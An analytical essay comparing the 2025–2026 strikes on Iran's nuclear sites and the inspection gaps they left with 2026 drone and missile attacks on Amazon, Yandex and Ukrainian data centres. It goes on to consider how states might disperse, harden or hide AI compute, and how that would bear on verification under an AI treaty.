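Inspectors knew a lot about the declared plants. In November 2024, after a trip to Iran, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi described Natanz and Fordow as under regular inspection (IAEA, 2024). His inspectors had themselves verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. They knew much less about the centrifuges, because since February 2021 Iran had barred inspectors from the workshops where centrifuges were made and assembled.

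On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran notified the agency of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing that day.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel's government argued that Iran was close to being able to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. Israel's attack was therefore preventive under the definitions used here. Natanz and Fordow had been Iran's main enrichment sites for years, so their concentration cannot explain why Israel struck in June 2025. By then, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown. An attack had also become less dangerous for Israel, which in 2024 had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

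Fordow's centrifuges were inside a mountain, where Israel's bombs could not reach them, so Israel needed American help to attack the plant effectively. The United States had bombs that could reach them, and on 22 June it attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in an operation that used 14 bunker-busting bombs.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The June attacks affected an unfinished reactor at Khondab and seven facilities that held nuclear material. Iran later told the agency that the new Isfahan plant had also been attacked. The other 13 facilities were untouched.

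Only four of Iran's 22 nuclear facilities were enrichment plants, located at three sites, and the attackers damaged or destroyed at least three of those plants. Counting all 22 facilities makes the programme look more spread out than its enrichment plants were. A count of data centres would be similarly misleading for an AI programme if only two of its many data centres could train its largest model.

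The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium probably survived the June strikes, although Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment.

Inspectors in Iran stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution asking for information about the uranium.

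By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 facilities that had not been bombed. The other was an early construction site with no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the bombed facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran wrote that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of threats. The bombing had thus closed the sites that the attackers most wanted inspectors to see. In February the agency asked to visit the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, after satellite images showed regular traffic at an entrance. Iran did not let it in.

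The United States and Iran held indirect talks on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification. They scheduled technical discussions for the week of 2 March, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By late March, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. At Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station, an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

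### What inspectors can no longer see

Since the 2026 war began, Bushehr has been the only Iranian nuclear facility inspectors could visit. Under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran, inspectors were to supervise work on Iran's nuclear material, including diluting the highly enriched uranium. In June Grossi predicted that inspections would follow, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). An Iranian spokesman had said the day before that no visits to the bombed sites were planned, and none has taken place. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

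In its most recent report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains uranium, and it is "increasingly concerned" that Iran will not let it find out (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

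Grossi told the board on 18 November that inspectors had lost track of the uranium at the bombed sites about 18 months earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month.

None of this proves that Iran has moved the uranium or is making a weapon. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan. dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in October he told the Security Council the agency had seen no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, but that satellites were no substitute for inspectors on the ground. The strikes stopped enrichment at the known plants, apparently for more than a year, but they also left inspectors unable to confirm the size or location of a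 stock that they had previously measured almost to the kilogram.

Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible confuses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from Iranian state media. At the end of November, Eslami said that the agency could not demand access to bombed sites unless it first condemned the bombing. The IAEA maintains that Iran's obligations continue whatever others have done. The attacks account for the largest gap in the agency's knowledge but not for every gap, since Iran had already stopped giving inspectors some kinds of access in 2021, four years before the strikes.

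### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

Several governments also seriously considered attacking nuclear plants that were as concentrated as the bombed sites, but decided against it.

In 1963 and 1964 China depended on one plant, at Lanzhou, to enrich uranium for its first bomb. There were no inspectors, and American officials relied on aerial and satellite photographs. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 his envoy raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting with the United States. According to Fuhrmann, American officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using small nuclear weapons.

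In April 1964, State Department planners advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. They thought an attack might delay the program by four or five years at best, and they doubted that the United States had found all the important plants. They were right to doubt this. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the device it tested that October used enriched uranium. An attack on the wrong plant could have started a war without stopping the test.

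By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. The answer was discouraging, and China agreed to border talks that autumn. Soviet leaders may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate. If so, the threat worked without an attack. China's nuclear force, though small and vulnerable, also gave them a reason for caution. Verification played no part, since China was outside the inspection system until the 1980s.

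In 1994, North Korea's plutonium programme was at a single complex, Yongbyon. South Korea had considered attacking it as early as 1991. IAEA inspectors knew the declared buildings and had found irregularities that suggested North Korea was hiding some of its plutonium. The crisis peaked when North Korea began unloading fuel that could have supplied plutonium for about five bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said the United States had been ready to risk war to stop the programme.

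American planners expected to be able to destroy the complex. The obstacle was North Korea's artillery near the border, which could do terrible damage to Seoul. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, warning that if the United States did "an Osirak", the North Koreans "will be coming south". Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and the two governments signed a deal in October.

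That deal froze Yongbyon under inspection for eight years but did not end the programme. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and also built an enrichment plant, which it showed to American visitors in 2010. Restraint therefore delayed the programme and helped outsiders learn about it. The attacks on Iran also caused a delay, but they left outsiders knowing less about Iran's programme.

Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but the Indian government called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been a possible and perhaps likely result. He also cites Indian officials' fear of international condemnation. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

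### Enrichment plants that nobody threatened

Several other countries concentrate enrichment even more than Iran did. Japan's commercial enrichment plant is at Rokkasho, Germany's is at Gronau and the Netherlands' is at Almelo. All three plants are under IAEA safeguards, their locations are well known, and no state has publicly threatened to bomb them to stop the host country from building a nuclear weapon.

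The spared plants could be misused quickly. Germany's Gronau plant can do about 3.6 million separative work units a year. At that rate, the work for one bomb would take about 13 hours, although the operators would have to rearrange the plant first or run the uranium through it several times. A short breakout time at a concentrated site is therefore not enough to provoke an attack. Germany's neighbours trust its government, have defence commitments from the same ally, and would have little reason to start a war over a breakout they do not expect.

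A poor relationship does not always lead to a threat either. Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, and he thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

Safeguards do not protect a plant from a war nearby. The IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May 2026, and that the plant then needed backup diesel generators. The UAE has no enrichment programme that an attacker could have wanted to stop. Similarly, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian industry.

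### What predicts an attack

The main statistical study is by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then tested which features of the two states went with an attack or a plan for one. Three did:

- The two had fought each other violently before.
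- The country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two governments had very different foreign policy interests.

None of these describes the layout of the programme. In his later survey, Fuhrmann discusses the number of facilities as one of several factors that may affect whether a raid succeeds. He notes that Iraq and Syria each had one crucial site when Israel attacked, while Iran had several. Writing before 2025, he thought this made a successful attack on Iran much less likely, though not impossible. He illustrates the point with these cases but does not test it statistically.

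The study's estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers got the same result when they re-ran the original data and code. If this is a logit coefficient, the usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome, a one-unit rise in the conflict measure multiplies the odds of an attack or a serious plan by about 17. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 120, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The risk can also remain low after a large increase. For example, a chance of one in 10,000 a year would rise to about 17 in 10,000.

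Another explanation, from Sobek, Foster and Robison, is that the danger of conflict changes as a state gets closer to a bomb. That fits Iran in 2025 better than Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, neither of which was on the verge of building one.

An earlier version of the paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), found that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deters states from attacking. Yet Fuhrmann writes that the United States spared China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. The study's definition of its cases may partly explain the discrepancy, because a government that plans a raid and then cancels it out of fear still counts as having seriously considered an attack. Fear of retaliation might deter governments from carrying out attacks much more than it deters them from planning them.

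These cases allow a rough check on the effect of concentration. The table excludes attacks during wars that had already started for other reasons, and includes only pairs of states with a history of fighting.

| Programme | Possible attacker | Where the key capability was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | One reactor | Attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | One reactor | Attacked |
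| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Two known enrichment sites and a newly declared one | Attacked |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | One enrichment plant | Spared |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Several plants | Spared |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | One enrichment plant | Spared |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | One complex | Spared |

Two of the five programmes with a single crucial site were attacked, as was one of the two with several. This comparison gives no sign that concentration made an attack more likely between hostile states. The spared countries had a credible way to retaliate or, in China's case in 1964, enough size and secrecy to make an attack's success doubtful.

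However, seven cases are far too few to rule out an effect of concentration. If exactly three of the seven programmes had been concentrated, and those were the three attacked, the match would still occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, since there are 35 ways to choose three programmes out of seven. If only two of the three matched, a result at least that close would occur by chance 37 percent of the time, so a single exception could make a real effect look like luck. The cases are also not independent, because Israel carried out or joined all three attacks, and officials planning later raids had studied Osirak.

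Concentration may also have an effect that the list does not show. A government might never seriously consider attacking a programme with fifty sites, because it would have no hope of success, so that programme would never appear in the data. States that fear attack also tend to disperse their programmes, as Iraq did after 1981. Dispersed programmes would then belong to the most threatened states, and could be attacked as often as concentrated ones even if dispersal protected them.

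Comparing Iran at different times is useful because its hostility with Israel hardly changed. From early 2016 until 2019, it enriched uranium at only one site, under an agreement that also kept its stock small and let inspectors monitor it closely. Israel sabotaged and bombed Iran's enrichment plants after the agreement had broken down, when Iran was enriching at two sites and had a large stock. The programme was therefore safest from attack when it was most concentrated. Hezbollah was also much stronger in those years, so fear of retaliation may explain some of Israel's restraint. If the agreement helped prevent attacks, it did so by giving Israel and the United States less to fear from the remaining site.

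## Attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 partly by striking Amazon data centres. In the autumn, Russia and Ukraine also struck each other's data centres. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative NBC News count of 27 attacks by 17 October and reports more since. These attacks help show how badly a strike hurts a data centre's owner and users, and why governments at war choose such targets. They cannot settle whether inspections help an attacker, because no inspectorate had visited these data centres to check an AI agreement.

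### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone struck close to an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive, affecting banks and consumer services.

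AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Bahrain region lost its first zone in March. AWS then advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

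On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Six months after the strikes, it was still working on the other two Emirati zones. It promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a power cut, which rarely affects two of them at once, but less well against an enemy who can attack one after another. The customers who fared best had copies in a different region, which they had a few weeks to make between the two failures.

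Brookings reports that, according to Iranian state media, the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Iran also published a list of potential targets, naming offices and infrastructure run by American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon may therefore have been targeted as much for being an American company as for anything its computers were doing.

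CSIS reports that a strike on 11 March also hit a data centre in Tehran that had links to Bank Sepah and held salary data.

### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to a Microsoft report cited by CEOBS, though some accounts call Iran's attack the first of its kind. In late September 2026 Russia attacked several data centres and internet providers in Kyiv within a week. About 100,000 households in and around the city temporarily lost internet access on 23 and 24 September, according to the Hungarian news site 444.hu, summarising a report by The Guardian. The next day an attack hit the offices of Datagroup, one of Ukraine's largest telecoms companies, and killed four people. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) adds that seven people were injured,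 including a child.

Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia wanted to disrupt the flow of information. People on the Russian side mockingly called the strikes "mandatory digital detox".

On 23 September a strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a company that hosts websites and registers internet addresses. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said that to prepare, the company had in effect doubled its capacity. Interfax-Ukraine reported his account, citing Scientific American.

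### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones struck Yandex data centres at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxi, delivery, email and payment services, and rents computing capacity to other companies. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga lost several of its modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). By Meduza's count, Yandex has six large data centres, so the strikes hit half of them in four days. UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers* counts only five, including one in Finland.

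Russians could not order taxis or food, and some could not access money they kept with Yandex. The disruption also affected banks, supermarkets, news sites, an airport, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose. Yandex's apps also failed in several neighbouring countries. After the Vladimir strike, more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services had problems, including the one software developers use to access its language model, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026).

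By the end of October, every service was available again with its main features. But Yandex withdrew its financial forecast for the year, Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026) reported. It had expected revenue to grow by about 20 percent.

On 10 November Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the cloud customers' data that the strikes had affected. The other 3 percent was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Yandex blamed critical equipment damage and customers' lack of external backups. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost no data.

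On 14 October Ukraine struck a data centre in the Saratov region that belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior manager at the bank said the strike had not affected operations. That is plausible, because the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the site as still under construction. However, UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war* mentions a large internet outage after an attack on a Sberbank data centre.

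### Three supercomputers that survived

Two of the Yandex sites also housed supercomputers that the company used to train its language models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. All three used Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. An unnamed source told Kommersant that the three machines made up 73 percent of Russia's supercomputing power, according to iXBT's *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026). Replacing them under sanctions could have taken two years.

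On 16 October, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Russia could not easily buy more A100s. Ten days later, Yandex announced that none of the three supercomputers was damaged. It had removed them from the old buildings and was setting them up at separate new sites, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *«Яндекс» разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). Yandex had good reason to reassure customers and investors, so its statement is not conclusive. If it is true, Russia lost some ordinary servers, a lot of building equipment and a few weeks of computing, but not its scarcest chips.

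These machines survived, and Yandex had moved its three clusters out within 18 days of the first strike. If the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues had been in force, the register would have been wrong for all three, and inspectors would have had to find the chips again and count them at the new sites. They would also have had to find out how many chips the fires had destroyed, since an owner could report working chips as lost and keep them. Inspectors in Iran face a similar problem with the uranium they can no longer measure.

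### Why MiroHost fared better than Yandex

The most obvious explanation is that a company with fewer sites needs more spare capacity. If a company with six equal sites loses one, each of the others must handle 20 percent more work, but if it loses three, each must handle 100 percent more.

Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data centre by regularly shutting down one of its six and shifting the load to the other five, according to BBC reporting cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. After the third strike, its cloud platform went into emergency mode, and one Russian analyst took this to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. MiroHost had roughly doubled its capacity, which is about what Yandex would have needed to cover the loss of three of its six sites, if all were the same size.

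But a lack of capacity cannot fully explain the outages, because services began to fail on 8 October, when Ukraine had hit only Sasovo. Many customers probably had no working copy elsewhere. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, says cloud companies already let customers spread their work over several regions, but many decline because it is expensive and complicated. The Russian government's account is more favourable to Yandex. According to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников*, the digital minister said the company had quickly moved its key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance.

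Several other differences between the two companies could explain the result:

- MiroHost lost one data centre, whereas Yandex lost the use of two and part of a third.
- MiroHost's reserves were in NATO countries, where Russia would have risked a much larger war by bombing them. Russian law requires companies to store users' data inside Russia, within range of the same drones.
- A website is much easier to copy than a payment system or a taxi service, whose records change every second.
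- Ukrainian companies had lived with air attacks since 2022. Yandex had not designed its data centres with drones in mind.

The two outcomes are also hard to compare. MiroHost's one in 20 is the share of customers who noticed a problem, while Yandex's 3 percent is the share of affected data that cannot be recovered. MiroHost's figure comes from its own president, and a company that had done worse might have been less willing to talk to a journalist.

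Oleksandr Hlushchenko, a Ukrainian technology consultant, attributes Russia's slow recovery partly to a worldwide equipment shortage caused by the AI boom. He estimates that in one year the price of computer memory rose five- to sevenfold and that of graphics cards three- to fivefold, according to InternetUA's *Дефіцит обладнання та бум ШІ ускладнюють відновлення дата-центрів «Яндексу»* (2026). He also doubts that other Russian data centres had enough free space to take everything.

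Ukraine's network as a whole gives some support for spreading out. According to 444.hu's summary of a Guardian report, the network's relatively decentralised structure makes it hard for one strike to cut off a whole city or region for long. The MiroHost case supports keeping reserves where the enemy will not attack them more than it supports spreading out. Fifty Russian sites would have been harder for Ukraine to disable than six, but a few sites in a safe country might have protected Yandex just as well.

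### What the attackers wanted

| Attack | Reason given | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon, March | The Bahrain site supported American forces | To weaken and punish a wartime enemy |
| Russia on Kyiv, September | According to Ukraine, to disrupt the flow of information | To put pressure on the enemy's economy and public |
| Ukraine on Yandex, October | An answer to Russia's strikes, and a way to disrupt military planning and communications | Reprisal, and to weaken the enemy |
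| Ukraine on Sberbank, October | Part of the same campaign | Probably the same |

All these attacks took place in wars that had already begun, and none was a preventive or preemptive strike on frontier AI training. The attacks on Yandex come closest, since it trained models at two of the sites, but Ukraine gave other reasons for them, and the machines used for training apparently survived. Stopping those machines would have made little difference to frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have a minimal effect on the global AI race, and cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is up to five years behind.

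President Zelensky called Ukraine's first strike a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. A senior official who knew about the operation said Ukraine wanted to show the Russians that both sides could play the same game, according to Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026).

Ukraine first struck Yandex 15 days after Russia destroyed MiroHost's data centre. Russia had more to lose from such an exchange because so many of its services relied on one company, yet it struck first. Either its leaders did not expect Ukraine to strike back at data centres or they did not care enough to hold back. Two states with exposed data centres may have little reason to start a war over them, judging by the arithmetic of preemption, but that did not protect the data centres once the war was under way.

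Zelensky also credited the strikes with a benefit that nobody had publicly planned for, saying there was less hatred and provocation on social media because there were fewer Russian bots. Cybersecurity experts reported that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level, but others soon disputed the claim.

### A small share of capacity, a large share of services

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 MW: 12 at Sasovo, 40 at Vladimir and 63 at Kaluga. Russia's data centres had about 1,800 MW in total at the start of 2026, according to URBC's *Могут быть проблемы на сервере*. Ukraine therefore disrupted much of the Russian internet by hitting sites with about 6 percent of the country's data centre capacity, and the two sites that stopped completely had less than 3 percent.

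This is a reason not to judge exposure by share of capacity alone. The world's five largest AI data centres also hold only a small share of its AI compute, but the harm from losing them would depend on who relied on them and whether other sites had spare capacity to take over their work. Other sites in Russia had very little. iXBT reports that even before Yandex's losses, Russian customers wanted 150 to 200 MW more than the market could supply.

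*Коли хмара стає мішенню*, iPress's translation of an essay from The National Interest, argues that data centres become more attractive targets in wartime as more of a country's economy, government and AI passes through relatively few of them. The attacks on Yandex fit that argument well, but those in Kyiv fit it less well because Russia attacked smaller providers in a country whose network was fairly decentralised. Russia may simply have wanted to hit as many providers as it could. Concentration made the attacks on Yandex more damaging, but it does not seem to have been necessary for an attack.

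### What the strikes cost

iXBT reported one estimate that a day without any Yandex services would cost about 4 billion roubles. That is close to the company's entire daily revenue, since Inc. Russia put its third-quarter revenue at 411 billion roubles, or about 4.5 billion a day. The actual cost was lower because the services never all failed at once.

Rebuilding the power, cooling and other engineering systems for a data centre the size of the one in Vladimir might cost 20 to 35 billion roubles, excluding servers. Replacing such equipment takes two to six months, and a new building takes about a year and a half. iXBT estimated that restoring Yandex's computing infrastructure could cost hundreds of billions of roubles, compared with the 350 billion in adjusted operating earnings that Yandex had expected for the whole year. iXBT published its estimate three days before Yandex said its supercomputers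 were intact, so the estimate is probably too high.

These three sites were small by AI standards and together had less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2. Replacing the chips alone at Colossus 2 would cost tens of billions of dollars, but an American company could buy new ones freely, at least until a treaty restricted their production. Sanctions already limit what Yandex can buy, which puts it in a similar position to a state under such a treaty. For both, it matters more that the chips survive than that the building does.

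Amazon's customers and Yandex's kept whatever data they had copied elsewhere, as an AI developer with a second copy of its model presumably would.

### A precedent

Madory expects people to remember 2026 as the year drone strikes on data centres became commonplace. Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that governments will now regard data centres as effective and legitimate targets, and that attacks on them will also occur in conflicts short of war. Lawyers are less sure that data centres are legitimate targets. An attempted arson at a data centre in Lithuania on 18 October might be an early example of an attack outside war. Lithuanian officials blamed Russia, although CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for the Starlink satellite network.

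The risk of escalation still makes these wars a poor guide to a crisis between the United States and China. But a government considering an attack on a data centre in such a crisis would know that other states had attacked data centres before, and that the owners had needed weeks or months to recover.

Some of the effects have outlasted the attacks. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that neither AWS nor its competitors in the region can reasonably promise customers that such attacks will not happen again, and that insurance there has become more expensive. Yandex now disclaims liability for drone and missile attacks, and the United Arab Emirates is revising its plans for a giant AI campus.

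## Dispersing, hardening and hiding compute

A state that expects attacks on its data centres can spread its compute over more sites (dispersal), make each site harder to destroy (hardening) or keep some sites secret (hiding). Dispersal gives inspectors more places to visit. Hardening can make a site awkward to inspect, but the state can still declare it. Hiding sites would violate any agreement that requires states to declare their compute, even if the state only wants to protect them from attack.

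### The Emirati redesign

The United Arab Emirates appears to be combining dispersal with hardening. In 2025 it announced a 26-square-kilometre, 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners. In September 2026 Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited six anonymous people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering putting some sites underground, and two people said the most sensitive data, such as military data, might be stored inside mountains. Three said the new design included air defences.

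G42 did not confirm any of this. It told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Both accounts could be true, because the sources expected the 1 GW first phase to go ahead at the original site with some extra protection. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

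If the sources are right, a fifth of the project's power would still be in one place. Secrecy would not protect that site. Its location was not public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a purported map of it. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Dispersal on this scale would not make verification much harder. If the other 4 GW went to ten sites, each would have 400 MW, far too much to hide from satellites. Inspectors would have eleven large sites to visit instead of one, and could still station a team at each.

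### Ball bearings, oil and China's Third Front

Almost every engine and vehicle in the Second World War needed ball bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar study of what the bombing had achieved, examined the industry's records. American bombers attacked on 17 August 1943, and by September output at Schweinfurt was down to 35 percent of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers by the Survey's count and did not return for four months.

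Germany used that time to disperse production, redesign equipment to need fewer scarce bearings and draw on its stocks. Bombs had damaged the machine tools much less than the buildings. By autumn 1944 output was back to its old level despite further raids, and the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production.

Germany did most of this dispersal after the first raid. If AI developers could do the same, a state could keep its compute in a few declared sites in peacetime and scatter it only when war came. Yandex removed its three supercomputers within 18 days, which suggests that this is possible for small clusters. It would be much harder for a site like Colossus 2, because few places have hundreds of megawatts of spare power and cooling. Developers also can't stockpile computing time the way Germany stockpiled bearings.

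Dispersed factories depended more on railways to move parts between them. The Survey judged that the later bombing of Germany's transport was the decisive blow to its economy. Data centres that train a model together depend on cables in a similar way.

Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq plant, which processes most of the country's crude oil, recovered from an attack without dispersing its operations. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field and halted production of 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half of the country's output. The state oil company kept up exports from its stocks, and within about three weeks the energy minister announced that it had restored its full capacity. Fast repair suits verification because the site stays in place and inspectors can keep visiting. A data centre operator would have to store spare transformers, pumps and chips elsewhere, and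 declare the chips. But repair works best after a single attack, and an enemy at war can strike again, as happened to Amazon in Bahrain.

China's Third Front shows how expensive it can be to disperse, harden and hide industry together. From 1964, fearing war with the United States and later with the Soviet Union, Mao Zedong's government built factories deep in the interior, with instructions that they be near mountains, scattered and concealed. The programme took roughly two fifths of the state's capital investment until 1980. Many plants were far from their suppliers, their customers and one another. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in *The Third Front* (1988) that the programme had left China's industrial output 10 to 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Soldiers spent years hollowing out a mountain at Fuling for a plutonium plant, which the government cancelled in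 1984 before it produced anything. The feared attack never came, so it is not known how much of this industry would have survived one.

### Hardening

Suppose a state hardens five data centres so that each attack on them has a 40 percent chance of success instead of 80 percent. If an enemy makes ten attacks, two on each site, the share of compute that the state can expect to keep rises from 4 to 36 percent. If the state instead spread the same compute across fifty unprotected sites, it could expect to keep 84 percent after ten attacks. But hardening can work very well against an enemy that lacks the right weapons, as it did for Iran's nuclear site at Fordow against Israel until the United States joined the attack.

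Burying a data centre protects it less than burying a centrifuge hall does. Hardware that uses 100 MW gives off about 100 MW of heat, so an underground site needs pipes, pumps and cooling equipment that reach the surface, and normally a power line too. An attacker could stop the work by hitting those. The chips and stored models would probably survive, and the owner could restart after repairs, so burial would still greatly benefit a state whose chips are hard to replace.

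The equipment on the surface also helps satellites find the site, so an owner gains little by leaving the site off the register. The main problem for inspectors is that a tunnel can easily hide an extra room. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a data centre with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do with plants, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Checking a tunnel is easiest while workers are still digging it, so a state that wanted others to trust a mountain site would have to invite inspectors years before it opened.

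Hardening also makes outsiders more dependent on access to the site. Satellite images can show trucks at a tunnel entrance, as at Isfahan, but not what the trucks are carrying.

### Training one model at several sites

Dispersing chips would do little to protect an AI developer if every training run had to stay on one campus. Most have done so because groups of chips exchange updates to the model after every round, and these updates can be as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

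DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. All *M* sites start with the same weights, θ. Each trains alone on its own data for *H* rounds, after which site *m* has slightly different weights, θ*ₘ*. The sites then work out the average change:

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θ*ₘ*)

In the simplest version, every site subtracts Δ from θ and continues training from the result. If a weight was 5.0 and two sites changed it to 4.6 and 4.8, the differences are 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.3, and both sites continue from 4.7. The published method also carries forward part of the previous changes, which produces better models than plain averaging. With *H* at 500, the sites exchange data once every 500 steps instead of after every step, and the original experiments found only a small loss of quality.

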